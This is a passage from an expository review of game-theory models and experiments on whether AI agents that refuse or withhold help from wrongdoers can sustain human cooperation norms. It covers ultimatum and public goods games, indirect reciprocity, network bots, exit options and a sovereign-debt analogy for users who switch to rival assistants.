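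Refusal can also protect the refuser from a bad deal. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of 1, and a receiver accepts or rejects the offer. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing. In the main version of the model, proposers offer either 0.5 or 0.1, and receivers either accept both offers or reject the lower one. Proposers and receivers form separate groups of 100 people each, and nobody changes roles.

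A receiver who rejects an offer of 0.1 gives up 0.1 to deny the proposer 0.9. People are tempted to accept, but an AI receiver can follow a fixed strategy of rejecting the low offer. Song and colleagues added such AI receivers and counted how many it took for people in both groups to become fully fair, with proposers offering half and receivers insisting on it. For comparison, they also tested AI proposers that always offer half.

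| AI agents added | Weak selection (β = 0.1) | Very strong selection (β = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Receivers that reject low offers | 1 | About 58 |
| Proposers that always offer half | 1 makes human proposers fair, but receivers only partly | No number works |
| Proposers that offer half only to receivers who insist on it | Improves fairness | About 8 |

A low offer earns a proposer 0.9 if the receiver accepts it, while a fair offer always earns 0.5. Low offers therefore earn less on average than fair ones once more than 44% of receivers reject them. When 58 AI receivers that reject low offers are added to the 100 people, rejections pass that threshold if 13 of the people also reject them.

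People in the receiving group gain nothing from rejecting low offers, so they would not start doing so for the payoff alone. But when all proposers offer half, receivers who would reject a low offer earn as much as those who would accept it, so people may copy the strict AI receivers without earning less. As with the Samaritan AI, part of the effect depends on people treating AI agents as role models. A single AI receiver suffices at β = 0.1 largely because of this, since at that intensity people copy one another almost at random.

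The proposers in the last row of the table find out what each receiver will accept and offer no more than that. Receivers who insist on half do better, so insisting spreads. This is efficient, but the proposers pay least to the people who ask for least. They also led to full fairness less often when Song and colleagues varied the offers, the number of AI agents and β, doing so in about half of all cases, compared with about 88% for combinations of always-fair proposers and strict receivers.

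An AI receiver resembles an assistant that refuses a bad deal, and an AI proposer resembles one that treats users differently based on their behavior. Under strong selection, fewer proposers than receivers are needed, but proposers need more information about people. The model assumes they have perfect information about what people will accept.

### Copying people in a public goods game

In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Hintze and Adami (2024) compared three policies for AI agents. They simulated 1,024 players over 10,000 generations. Each game had one central player and four others, and AI agents replaced some of those four.

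Under the first policy, AI agents always contributed. Players collected more from the pot but were no more willing to contribute, because contributing was still worthwhile only when the multiplier reached 5, the same threshold as without AI.

Under the second, the central player decided whether the AI agents contributed. Players had the AI agents contribute and kept their own money. A Michigan State University press release about the study, *Can AI make society less selfish?*, describes this as making the situation worse, but in the paper the multiplier needed for cooperation did not change.

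Under the third, each AI agent did whatever the central player did, and only this policy worked. If a share ρ of the k other group members copies the player, contributing 1 brings in another ρk from the AI agents, while withholding it makes them withhold theirs. Contributing then pays if the multiplier r is at least

(k + 1)/(ρk + 1).

In a group of five, one AI agent lowers the required multiplier from 5 to 2.5, and two lower it to 1.7. A multiplier of 3 is enough if more than a sixth of the other members copy the player. As in Booker and colleagues' formula, these thresholds do not depend on how the other people in the group behave.

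The AI agents can be so effective because they supply their own contributions, and the player does not have to give anything back. They also have error-free information about what the player will do. Hintze and Adami acknowledge that noise could weaken the result.

In a real group, an AI agent that withholds its contribution because of one free-rider makes the pot smaller for everyone. Hintze and Adami count only the central player's payoff in each game, so their results leave out this loss to the others. An assistant can usually refuse one user without affecting the rest, so the donation game is a better model in that respect. Anthropic's weekly caps, which apply to all subscribers, are closer to what these AI agents do.

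Michigan State University also announced that the AI agents "override natural human greed", but no humans took part in the study. Each player was represented by a probability of contributing, which changed through selection and mutation. Hintze and Adami caution that emotions, social norms and biases also affect what people do.

### What the thresholds take for granted

The simplest thresholds assume that the AI always recognises defectors. If it does not, the condition from Booker and colleagues' model becomes

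α × (share of defectors refused − share of cooperators refused) > c/b.

Suppose an AI refuses 90% of defectors and, by mistake, 10% of cooperators. With b = 3 and c = 1, the refusing share must exceed 42%, compared with 33% if the AI made no mistakes. If it refuses 60% of defectors and 10% of cooperators, the required share is 67%. If the difference between the two refusal rates is less than one third, no share is large enough, even if people deal only with the AI.

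Mistakenly refusing a cooperator weakens the incentive to cooperate as much as failing to refuse a defector. A provider that responds to misuse with stricter safeguards may catch more offenders, but this doesn't strengthen deterrence if the refusal rate rises by as many percentage points among users who did nothing wrong.

The 2025 model by Pires and Santos also requires all AI agents to share one judgement. They suggest that this could result from a single central AI, a common database or perfect communication between agents. This assumption reasonably describes one provider that keeps a record of each account, but it fits separate companies badly. One company's assistant may have no record of what a user did with another's, so their judgements can differ, much as people's do.

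Sharing one judgement also has a drawback, because when the AI in this model misjudges someone, every copy of it makes the same mistake. If half of a person's interactions are with the AI, one wrong label can deprive them of half of their help until the AI reassesses them. With independent judges, another might still help. Pires and Santos say they study discrimination by AI to learn its consequences and do not endorse it.

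People in these models cannot change how often they meet the refusing AI. In Booker and colleagues' model, this rate is α, the AI agents' share of the population, and in Pires and Santos' second model it is a fixed probability. On Fu and colleagues' network, people cannot move away from a neighbouring bot. Defectors would gain most from avoiding the AI, since it is the one partner that never helps them. A refused user who switches to a more obliging assistant has a lower α, because they meet the refusing AI less often.

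## Whether people treat an AI's refusal as a sanction

A refusal deters people only if they expect it and mind losing the help. Onlookers also have to accept that the refuser was entitled to refuse. Experiments with bots have tested parts of this. People seem to respond to the prospect of losing a bot's help much as they do to losing a person's, but they care less about how others treat bots than about how they treat people.

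### Refusal by a bot and refusal of a bot

*Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two online experiments in the United States. In one, 2,192 people played in loops of two participants and two bots. Players could give up to 10 tokens to the next player in the loop, and each token doubled in value when given. Before deciding, they learned how much that player had just given to someone else. The bots gave the next player as much as that player had just given, so they rewarded generosity and punished selfishness. About half of the participants knew which players were bots, and the rest believed that everyone was human.

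Participants who knew about the bots gave 0.54 tokens less on average. Almost all of this difference came from those whose recipient was a known bot, apparently because they considered bots less deserving of help. Knowing that a bot would decide how much to give them made no significant difference. Participants who knew about the bots also cared as much about their reputation as those who thought they were playing only with humans.

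In the other experiment, 1,985 people each made 16 separate decisions about whether to give away a token. Sometimes a third player learned of the decision before choosing whether to give the participant a token. The odds of giving were about four times as high in those cases as when the decision was private, whether the third player was a bot or a person.

This result favours the refusing AI in Booker and colleagues' model, since people were more generous when a bot might later withhold help from them. However, participants never learned whether anyone had given them a token, so the experiment measured the effect of expecting a possible refusal, not reactions to an actual one.

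Participants also chose whether to help a person after learning how that person had treated somebody else:

| What the person had done | Participants who then helped them |
|---|---|
| Given a token to a person | 68% |
| Given a token to a bot | 63% |
| Refused a person | 16% |
| Refused a bot | 22% |

Refusing to give a token to a person lowered a participant's own chance of receiving one by 52 percentage points, and refusing a bot lowered it by 41. A token was worth two to whoever received it, so the expected loss was 1.04 tokens for refusing a person and 0.82 for refusing a bot. Since refusing also saved one token, participants could expect to lose 0.04 tokens overall by refusing a person and gain 0.18 by refusing a bot.

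If this carries over to assistants, their refusals could do more for norms that protect people than for norms that protect the assistant. Onlookers would probably be more forgiving of someone who is cruel to Claude than of someone who is cruel to a colleague. However, the bots in these experiments were only pictures of robots with a letter for a name, and Harrell and Traeger think people might treat more humanlike bots more generously.

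### Exploiting a machine that cooperates

People may treat a machine worse because they expect less retaliation from it. In *Exploiting the machine*, Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025) had people play the prisoner's dilemma either with each other or with an artificial agent acting on behalf of a person. In single-round games, people were equally likely to cooperate with either. In games with a fixed number of rounds, they cooperated less with the artificial agent. They were also more likely to defect against it while expecting it to cooperate.

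People can exploit a machine this way only while it keeps cooperating, so they should do it less when the machine visibly responds to defection. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 126 people played repeated games with no fixed end against GPT-5.2. They could chat with it either before every round or only before the first round of each game. They cooperated at high rates, and their chats contained more explicit commitments to a strategy and fewer emotional or social messages than chats between people. Anwar and Georgalos conclude that conditional rules sustained this cooperation, without the trust that develops between people. The 108 people in the comparison group came from an earlier experiment by other researchers, so the groups may have differed in more than whether they played against a machine.

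A bot's conduct can also affect how people treat each other afterwards. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, report two experiments with 4,171 participants. People who played with a bot cooperated less with it than others did with a human, and then cooperated less with a new human partner. Bots that played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move, promoted later cooperation between people, while uncooperative bots reduced it.

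Tit-for-tat bots and uncooperative bots both withhold help, but only tit-for-tat bots let people regain it by cooperating. Users who can see that a refusal follows from their own conduct may respond like the people who played against tit-for-tat. Users refused by an oversensitive safeguard are more like the people whose partner never cooperated, and they may take it out on someone else.

How people treat artificial agents also differs between countries. Participants in the United States cooperated less with artificial agents than with people, and felt bad about exploiting people but not artificial agents, whereas participants in Japan treated the two alike. Most of the experiments described here used participants from a single country, so their results may not apply to an assistant's users worldwide.

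### Children and a robot with a reputation

In one experiment, children extended indirect reciprocity to a robot. Neto, Pires and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions*, recruited 131 children aged 8 to 10 and analysed the choices of 116. Each child watched a robot play a game with another child, whom the experimenters had secretly told to cooperate. The robot cooperated in front of half of the children and kept its LEGO bricks in front of the other half. Each child then played with the robot. Of those who had seen it cooperate, 81% cooperated, compared with 36% of those who had seen it keep its bricks.

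The children may have been protecting themselves rather than punishing the robot. Cooperating meant risking three bricks to gain two more, which was worthwhile only if the robot was at least 60% likely to cooperate too. A child who had just seen the robot keep its bricks had good reason to doubt that it was.

The experiment also differs from an assistant refusing a user, because the children judged the robot. Neto and colleagues simulated robots that learned from players who behaved like the children. With the experiment's payoffs, two of three simple learning algorithms came to cooperate most of the time. People's refusals can therefore train a machine that learns from its payoffs, but the simulations don't show whether a machine's refusals can change how a child behaves.

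### How people judge a justified refusal

The theory requires that refusing a wrongdoer does not damage the refuser's reputation. *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) reports three experiments that tested this, each with 200 people in Japan. Participants read about a person who helped or refused someone with a good or bad reputation, then rated the helper or refuser from 3 to 15. In one scenario, a restaurant worker asked a colleague to take over a night shift. The table gives the median ratings implied by the paper's statistical analysis.

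| What the person did | Night shift | Personal advice | Giving game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helped someone good | 13 | 13 | 11 |
| Helped someone bad | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Refused someone bad | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Refused someone good | 6 | 6 | 8 |

Ratings of justified refusal clustered around nine, the midpoint of the scale, instead of splitting into approval and disapproval, so most participants seem to have withheld judgement. They also approved of helping someone bad, which counts as bad under stern judging. A company that took in a rival's banned users might therefore face little criticism.

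A later study, *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki, 2025), used 18 scenarios in which the donor and the recipient could each have a good, neutral or bad reputation. Helping raised the donor's reputation by one step, unless it was already good. Refusing usually lowered it by one step, but refusing someone with a bad reputation left it unchanged.

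In theory, this is enough to sustain cooperation. When Yamamoto and colleagues simulated a population that followed this rule, with b = 3 and c = 1, most players ended up helping people with good or neutral reputations and refusing those with bad ones, and nearly every interaction was then cooperative. Refusers do not need praise as long as nobody blames them. But the simulation assumed that everyone agreed on reputations.

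All these scenarios involved refusals by people. Pires and Santos's private-opinion model assumes that observers condemn every refusal by an AI. This may be too pessimistic, because at least some observers do not shun a machine for excluding someone. Neto and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which children chose to interact with a group of robots after watching the robots exclude another child.

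### When an AI delivers the verdict

People hesitate to judge a justified refusal, so they might accept someone else's verdict. Yamamoto and Suzuki tested whether it matters if that verdict comes from an AI, in *Exploring condition in which people accept AI over human judgements*. Their account of the work, *When humans hesitate, do we trust AI?*, describes two experiments about an employee who refused to help a badly behaved colleague.

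In the first experiment, participants saw either a human or an AI manager call the refusal good or bad. They were somewhat less accepting of negative verdicts, but whether the manager was a human or an AI made no significant difference. In the second, participants saw two managers disagree. They preferred the AI's verdict when the AI approved of the refusal and a human condemned it, but favoured neither verdict when the positions were reversed.

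Yamamoto and Suzuki suggest that a human manager who approves may seem to endorse retaliation, while an AI may seem to be applying a rule. They did not measure what participants thought about the managers' motives, so this is a guess. If they are right, an AI could make someone else's refusal more acceptable. An assistant that defends its own refusal is in a weaker position because it is judging its own case.

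In a three-part study, *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, Liu and Moore found that people's willingness to act on an AI's moral verdict depended partly on how well it matched what they already believed and partly on their general attitude to AI. The same factors affected how fair they considered the AI. A user who sees nothing wrong with a smear campaign is therefore unlikely to take an assistant's refusal to help with one as deserved criticism, and may see it only as an obstacle.

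Language models disagree about whether refusing to help bad people is justified. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 43,200 examples of people helping or refusing to help each other. Nearly all the models approved of helping good people and disapproved of refusing them. Most also approved of helping bad people, but they differed on refusing them. Many models' judgments fell between image scoring, under which such a refusal is bad, and simple standing, under which it is acceptable.

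Pires and colleagues then simulated populations that adopted these verdicts. When reputations were shared and the benefit of cooperation was five times its cost, agents cooperated about 51% of the time under image scoring, 75% under simple standing and 96% under stern judging. The verdicts of Llama 3.3 70B, the only model close to stern judging, led to more cooperation than any other model's, but to almost none when opinions were private.

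When Pires and colleagues told the four models they tested to maximise cooperation, all four moved towards image scoring, which judges people only by whether they help. The models became more likely to condemn justified refusals, although most theorists consider such refusals necessary for stable cooperation. Their verdicts also varied with people's gender and apparent cultural background. Companies have since replaced these models, so newer assistants may judge differently.

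Judging is harder in groups, because a group may have one bad member and several good ones. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that under the most successful rules, good players contribute when everyone else is good and stop as soon as one member is bad. Language models became more punitive when they had more social information, but they did not follow this pattern consistently. An assistant that did follow it would withhold help from a whole team because of one member, and the innocent members might reasonably blame the assistant.

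### Software that changes who deals with whom

Instead of refusing wrongdoers itself, software can help people to avoid them. Shirado and Christakis (2020), in *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, placed 1,024 people in 64 groups of 16. In each of 30 rounds, players could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents. They had to treat all their neighbours alike, and could occasionally make or break links. In most groups, each player also started with one bot as a neighbour. Some of the bots gave players extra chances to change their human neighbours:

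| What the bots offered | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Random changes of neighbours | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| New links to cooperators | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| A chance to cut links to defectors | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Players were free to ignore the offers. Cutting links to defectors let cooperators cluster together and eventually earn more than defectors. This also worked when players knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them.

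Bots that played tit-for-tat and offered no changes had little effect, probably because each player had only one as a neighbour. Players had 5.4 neighbours on average, so cooperating cost them about 27 cents a round, while the bot's response was worth 10 cents. By Booker and colleagues' formula, half of a player's interactions would have to be with such bots for cooperation to pay, and here the share was less than a fifth.

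*Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023) reported a better approach than separating defectors from cooperators. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues trained a planner, a program that recommends which links to make or break, by trial and error in simulated games. They then compared it with simpler methods in 48 groups of 16 people, who played 15 rounds for the same payoffs as in Shirado and Christakis's game. Players could again reject the recommendations.

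Cooperation began at about 70%. By the last round it had fallen to 42.8% in groups with fixed links, 57.0% with random recommendations and 61.2% when the software separated defectors from cooperators. Under the trained planner it rose to 77.7%.

The planner linked cooperators to each other and broke links between defectors. It left defectors with a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators. Early in the game it often recommended new links between defectors and cooperators, and later it protected cooperators more. McKee and colleagues wrote simple rules that imitated this approach and tested them on another 224 people, with similar success. Giving people more links regardless of their conduct made cooperation collapse.

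Defectors under the planner never earned less on average than cooperators, so lower earnings cannot explain why people cooperated. This is hard to reconcile with models in which behaviour changes only through payoffs. McKee and colleagues suggest fairness and conformity as possible motives. Having few neighbours may also have helped, because cooperating cost 5 cents per neighbour. In Shirado and Christakis's data, too, people cooperated more when they had fewer neighbours and more of those neighbours cooperated.

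That may also explain why offering new links to cooperators failed in the 2020 experiment. The bots linked defectors to cooperators without removing any links, so defectors gained more neighbours and cooperators gained neighbours who exploited them. The trained planner kept defectors in contact with cooperators while protecting the cooperators. An assistant could try something similar by limiting what an offender can do while still helping with harmless work, as Claude does when it declines a single request. However, the people around the planner's defectors influenced them, and a user alone with an assistant lacks that influence.

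*A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) reviews mixed results for bots that simply cooperate or reciprocate, and finds that their success depends on their position in a network or on whether they can offer people a way to leave defectors. Researchers have also moved from recommending links to allocating resources. Koster and colleagues (2025) used human data to train a planner for small groups that share a common resource. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends this idea to larger networks and turns the trained planner's behaviour into readable rules, but tests the approach only in simulations.

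### What users do after a refusal

A refused user may apologise, get angry, try again or leave. The experiments above are little help in predicting which, because no participant abused an assistant and then lost access to it. Some users do get angry and insult the assistant after a safety refusal. The user in the Takaichi case apparently left only partly, taking the refused task elsewhere but still using ChatGPT for other work.

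Feinberg and colleagues' participants contributed more after a round of exclusion, which is the nearest finding to an apology. But the people they rejoined could find out what they had done, whereas a new chat with Claude usually has no record of the earlier one, so the user has nothing to make up for. A permanently banned user also has no reason to apologise, unless the provider hears appeals.

A provider could find out more by randomly varying whether its assistant responds to persistent abuse by declining, warning the user or ending the conversation. It could then count apologies, further insults, new chats and cancelled accounts over several weeks. The analysis would have to include users who left. Otherwise, abuse could appear to fall because the most abusive users had switched to a rival, where they might behave as before.

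The experiments' small stakes are a less serious weakness than they may seem. Harrell and Traeger paid participants in their reciprocity experiments $3 plus a bonus of up to $4, which is trivial compared with losing an account that holds months of work. But people who misuse an assistant may also have far more to gain than the participants did. If the gain from breaking a norm and the loss from being refused both grow a hundredfold, their ratio, c/b, stays the same. The games don't show how the gain and the loss compare for a real user, or whether someone facing a large loss thinks about it in the same way.

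Players in Shirado and Christakis's groups knew exactly who had defected in the last round, whereas an assistant has to infer a user's intentions from a few messages. Shirado and Christakis list the accuracy of the bots' information among the things they did not test. Participants in these experiments also could not switch to a competing bot. McKee and colleagues propose that future experiments let people opt out of dealing with the software altogether.

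## What happens when the excluded can go elsewhere

In the models and experiments so far, people who lost help could rarely replace it, but users of an assistant usually can. How much a refusal deters them depends on how much of the lost help they can get elsewhere and how easily.

### Regaining part of the refused help

In Booker and colleagues' model, a defector gets nothing when the AI refuses to help, and cooperation pays if α > c/b. Their paper does not cover defectors who find help elsewhere, but a simple calculation extends the condition to them. Let s be the recovery share, the fraction of the refused benefit that a person regains from another source. Each refusal then costs a defector (1 − s)b instead of b, so cooperators earn more than defectors only if

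α(1 − s)b > c.

The table shows the refusing share that this requires when c is 1.

| Recovery share (s) | Refusing share needed if b = 3 | Refusing share needed if b = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 44% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 25% |
| 0.75 | No share is enough | 40% |
| 0.9 | No share is enough | No share is enough |

With b = 3, the limit is a recovery share of two thirds. Above that, people do better by defecting even if every interaction is with the refusing AI. In general the limit is 1 − c/b, so when substitutes are good, refusal can sustain the norm only if the help is worth many times what people save by breaking it.

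The recovery share depends on the chance of finding a substitute and on its quality. Someone who finds another willing assistant four times out of five, and gets three quarters of the usual benefit from it, has a recovery share of 0.6. Trying more assistants raises the chance of finding a willing one. Suppose each rival assistant is just as good and would refuse the user 70% of the time, independently of the others. A user who tries three rivals finds help 66% of the time, and the refusing share would have to exceed 97%. A user who tries four finds help 76% of the time, and no refusing share is enough.

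Mistaken refusals raise the requirement further. If the AI refuses 90% of defectors and 10% of cooperators, as before, the refusing share needed rises from 42% to 83% when people regain half of the benefit. But cooperators refused by mistake also regain half, so good alternatives protect innocent users as well as weakening the deterrent.

### Weighing one breach against future use

The condition above treats every refusal separately, but a user who moves all their work to a rival stops meeting the refusing assistant, which reduces α to zero. Such a user only has to decide whether a breach is worth the risk of having to move.

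Suppose a breach is worth g to the user, and the provider responds by excluding them for good with probability p. The assistant is worth v to them in each period, and the next-best assistant is worth v′. Moving has a one-off switching cost of k. The user gives the next period a weight of δ compared with the present one, where δ is below 1 because people are impatient and may stop needing an assistant. Exclusion then costs them δ(v − v′) in the next period, δ²(v − v′) in the one after, and so on, which adds up to δ(v − v′)/(1 − δ). The threat deters the breach if

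g < p[δ(v − v′)/(1 − δ) + k].

This is also a simple calculation, not a published result about AI, although one of the exit models discussed below contains a special case of it.

Suppose an assistant is worth $100 a month more to a user than it costs, δ is 0.9 per month, and moving to a rival takes $50 worth of time.

| Situation | Value of next-best option per month | Switching cost | Loss if excluded | Largest breach deterred if p = 0.5 | Largest breach deterred if p = 0.1 |
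|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No other assistant | $0 | $0 | $900 | $450 | $90 |
| Distant rival | $40 | $50 | $590 | $295 | $59 |
| Close rival | $95 | $50 | $95 | $47.50 | $9.50 |
| Ended chat, new one available | $100 | $0.10 | $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.01 |

When the user can switch to a close rival, a breach worth $100 leaves them better off even if a ban is certain, so better detection cannot make up for the option to switch. Ending a chat that the user can immediately replace deters almost nothing at any value of p. The ten cents in the table is the value of the few seconds it takes to start again.

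The loss depends on the difference between the two assistants, not on how useful either is. If both become worth $100 a month more, the user depends on AI much more heavily but still loses only $95 by being banned. Building a lot of work around one assistant does raise the loss, because it increases k and perhaps v − v′.

Users who keep accounts with several companies have already incurred the switching cost and can move a task in seconds. A short horizon also weakens the threat. If δ is 0.5, roughly right for someone who expects to need the assistant for about two months, being left with the distant rival costs $110 instead of $590. A person who opens an account for a single campaign may have an even shorter horizon.

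### A debtor who no longer needs to borrow

Economists met this problem in lending to governments. Foreign lenders can seldom seize much of a country's property, so it is not obvious why countries repay. One explanation was that defaulting would ruin a country's reputation and keep it from borrowing again. In *Sovereign Debt*, Bulow and Rogoff (1988) proved that this threat cannot support any lending to a small country under "fairly general conditions", as the 1989 published version puts it, because the country can replace what its lenders gave it.

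In an invented example, a country earns 120 in good years and 80 in bad ones, and the two are equally likely. Under an informal agreement, it pays foreign lenders 20 in each good year and receives 20 in each bad one, so it can spend 100 every year. In a good year, it breaks the agreement and uses the 20 it owes to buy insurance from other investors, paying in advance. At an interest rate of 5%, a fairly priced policy costing 20 pays 41 if the next year is bad and 1 if it is good. If the country buys another such policy every year, it can spend 101 in each later year. It is then better off than before, even though its old lenders never deal with it again.

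The proof extends this to any such agreement. At some point, the country's debt must be about as large, relative to its future income, as it will ever be. The country can then stop paying and use the same money to buy at least as much insurance as the agreement gave it. Lenders who foresee this will not lend in the first place.

The money that the country keeps by defaulting pays for the substitute, much as a banned user's subscription fee can go to a rival.

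Bulow and Rogoff also consider a country that would be worse off leaving its current lenders, for instance because those lenders can serve it more efficiently. The country can then borrow on its reputation no more than the real cost of switching, which Bulow and Rogoff expected to be small compared with what most poor countries owed. The condition for repeated use of an assistant has the same limit. If the next-best assistant is equally good, v − v′ is zero, and even a ban that is certain to follow a breach can deter only breaches worth less than k.

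Lenders are in a stronger position when they can do more than refuse new loans. If they can seize a country's assets abroad or obstruct its trade, the country can borrow up to the expected value of those penalties, and a reputation for repaying does not let it borrow more. Anthropic's reports of child sexual abuse to the authorities work similarly, because an offender cannot avoid prosecution by switching to another assistant.

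The theorem requires that lenders compete and that the country can safely hold assets abroad. Bulow and Rogoff cite historical research which found that countries' access to credit did not seem to depend on their past repayments. But defaulters usually had to settle their old debts before they could get new loans, so exclusion did put some pressure on them. Bulow and Rogoff attribute that pressure to creditors' legal rights. An assistant's provider has fewer such rights over a user who has moved to a rival, since most misuse leaves no debt to collect.

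### Leaving for a fixed payoff

Game theorists have modelled exit in several ways, and the results depend on what people find outside. In some models, a person who leaves gets the same payoff whatever others do. In others, they look for a new partner, whom they may exploit in turn. *Opting out against defection leads to stable coexistence with cooperation* distinguishes these two kinds of model from a third, in which people change their links in a network, as Shirado and Christakis's participants did.

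Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, study the case where players get a fixed payoff after a partnership ends. Two players meet repeatedly. Each gets 3 per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. Either player can end the partnership, after which both live alone and get z per round. After each round, the game continues with probability β (not the intensity of selection here). Conditional cooperators leave as soon as their partner defects.

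Someone who defects on a conditional cooperator gains 2 once and then gets z instead of 3. Cooperation is therefore stable if

2 < β(3 − z)/(1 − β).

This is the repeated-use condition when exclusion is certain and there is no switching cost. Cooperation is stable as long as living alone yields less than 2.78 at β = 0.9, or less than 2.33 at β = 0.75.

A very poor outside payoff can also hinder cooperation. If the outside payoff, z, is below 1, mutual defection is better than living alone, so defectors can remain established, as they can in an ordinary repeated game. At β = 0.9, conditional cooperators do better than defectors in a population of defectors if z exceeds 1.11, because they lose one round and then live alone, which is better than continued mutual defection. Between 1.11 and 2.78, conditional cooperation is the only stable behaviour among the strategies that Khodarinova and Webb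 first consider. If z is above 3, everybody lives alone.

Cooperation can also be partial. At β = 0.75 and z = 2.5, living alone is attractive enough that some people still defect, and the population settles at 87.5% conditional cooperators and 12.5% defectors. Once the first encounters have determined who is with whom, about 22% of people live alone at any time.

A higher z thus helps people who leave a defector, but it also reduces the defector's loss when they leave. For an assistant, only the second effect matters much. A provider with millions of customers loses very little by dropping one, so its threat is credible even without a good outside option, while the user's outside option can only weaken the deterrent.

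The benefit of exit also depends on people meeting again or having reputations. In *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (Shen, Jusup and colleagues, 2020), mutual cooperation has a payoff of 1, mutual defection has a payoff of 0, and leaving has a fixed payoff in between. If strangers meet only once and know nothing about each other, everyone ends up leaving, however small the exit payoff. If they meet repeatedly or know each other's reputations, even a tiny exit payoff removes defection, because leaving is better than mutual defection and, once the defectors have gone, cooperating is better than leaving.

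Cooperators, defectors and people who leave usually displace one another in cycles when they interact with fixed neighbours on a grid. Cooperators replace those who leave, defectors exploit the cooperators, and leaving then becomes attractive again. If the payoff for leaving is above about 0.52, just over half the payoff for mutual cooperation, nearly everybody leaves.

Shen and colleagues took their idea from a theory about the Chinese famine of 1958 to 1962. The economist Justin Yifu Lin argued that when the government made it impossible to leave a farming collective, members lost their main protection against free-riders. Other economists disagree about how much this contributed to the famine. In Lin's account, hard-working members could threaten to leave and deprive free-riders of their labour. A user who leaves an assistant after a ban deprives only the provider of a benefit.

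People can also leave and come back. In *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games*, Chen, Zhou and Wang (2022) simulated groups of three who played a public goods game many times and could sit out any round for a fixed payoff. Cooperation reached about 94%, far more than when participation was compulsory. Players using the most successful strategies responded to defection by opting out for one round and defecting for another, in either order, before cooperating again. Without these strategies in the simulation, cooperation fell to about 72%.

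These strategies work only if members who sit out don't earn too much. Suppose each member contributes 1 and the pot grows by a factor of 1.4, so each member of a fully cooperative group earns 0.4. According to the formula of Chen and colleagues, the strategies are stable only if sitting out earns a member no more than about 0.27, or two thirds of what cooperation earns.

### Leaving to find someone new

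A banned user who goes back to doing the work by hand gets something like a fixed payoff. One who moves to another assistant can break the norm again, so models in which excluded players find new partners fit that case better. According to *On the reliability of unreliable information* (Mitchell, Bryson and colleagues, 2016), Enquist and Leimar described in 1993 how free-riders can defect and move on before facing the consequences when people are mobile and rarely meet again.

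*Repeated games with partner choice* (Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues, 2025) models players who can leave after any round and join a pool, where they meet a new partner who knows nothing about their past. If everyone cooperates from the first round, as most assistants do with a new user, cooperation cannot last. With b = 3 and c = 1, a player who defects against each new partner and then leaves gets 3 in every round, while players who cooperate with each other get 2.

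Cooperation can survive if partners first go through a period without it. In the simplest version, both players defect in the first round of every partnership, then cooperate, and leave if the other defects in a later round. Suppose a partnership that neither player ends has a 0.8 probability of continuing to another round. Players who follow this rule average a payoff of 1.6 per round, while a cheat who defects in the first two rounds and then leaves for a new partner averages only 1.33.

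Providers could copy this by limiting what new accounts can do until the user builds a good record. A banned user would have to wait again at the next provider, which raises the switching cost k. Honest newcomers would have to wait too. In the example, waiting reduces the average payoff from 2 to 1.6, and a company that wants to attract its rivals' customers has good reason to skip the waiting period.

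Leaving punishes a lone defector less than staying and retaliating does. A 2024 version of the paper by Graser and colleagues compares players who leave a defector with players who stay and defect in return. With the same numbers, a player who always defects averages 1.33 among people who leave and 0.48 among people who stay and retaliate. Leaving frees the defector to exploit someone else instead of keeping them in a partnership that produces nothing. A provider that closes an account also frees the offender in this way. Keeping the account open with fewer features might hold the offender for longer, but only if they did not go elsewhere anyway.

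Even so, the option to leave raised cooperation in simulations by Graser and colleagues. The increase averaged 42% across the benefits and partnership lengths they tested, although the figure depends on the range tested. Cooperators stay with each other and seldom return to the pool, so defectors, who return constantly, mostly meet other defectors when there are many of them.

*Leave and let leave*, by Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Vega-Redondo, describes the same process in a simpler model. Each player always cooperates or always defects, and can leave or stay depending on what the partner did. Nobody retaliates or has a reputation. In simulations with 400 players, cooperation was almost absent when players lived for fewer than eight rounds on average, and substantial when they lived for more than 30. With an average life of 20 rounds, the population could move back and forth between these two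 states. Cooperators need long lives because they may lose out to several defectors before finding another cooperator, and only a lasting partnership makes up for those losses.

In this model, the threat of being left limits defection but does not eliminate it, even in long-lived populations. Apart from cooperators who leave defectors, the most common type is the defector who also leaves defectors and keeps looking for someone to exploit.

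*Is cooperation viable in mobile organisms?* finds that a simple rule of leaving uncooperative groups favours cooperators if they tolerate few defectors. People move often at first and later settle into large, stable groups.

Defectors do badly in these models because they need cooperators, who are hard to find in a pool full of defectors. Someone misusing an assistant needs no such partner, because a permissive assistant will help them however many other offenders it serves. The main reason exit helps cooperation in these models therefore does not apply when a banned user switches assistants.

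### How offenders gather at the most permissive provider

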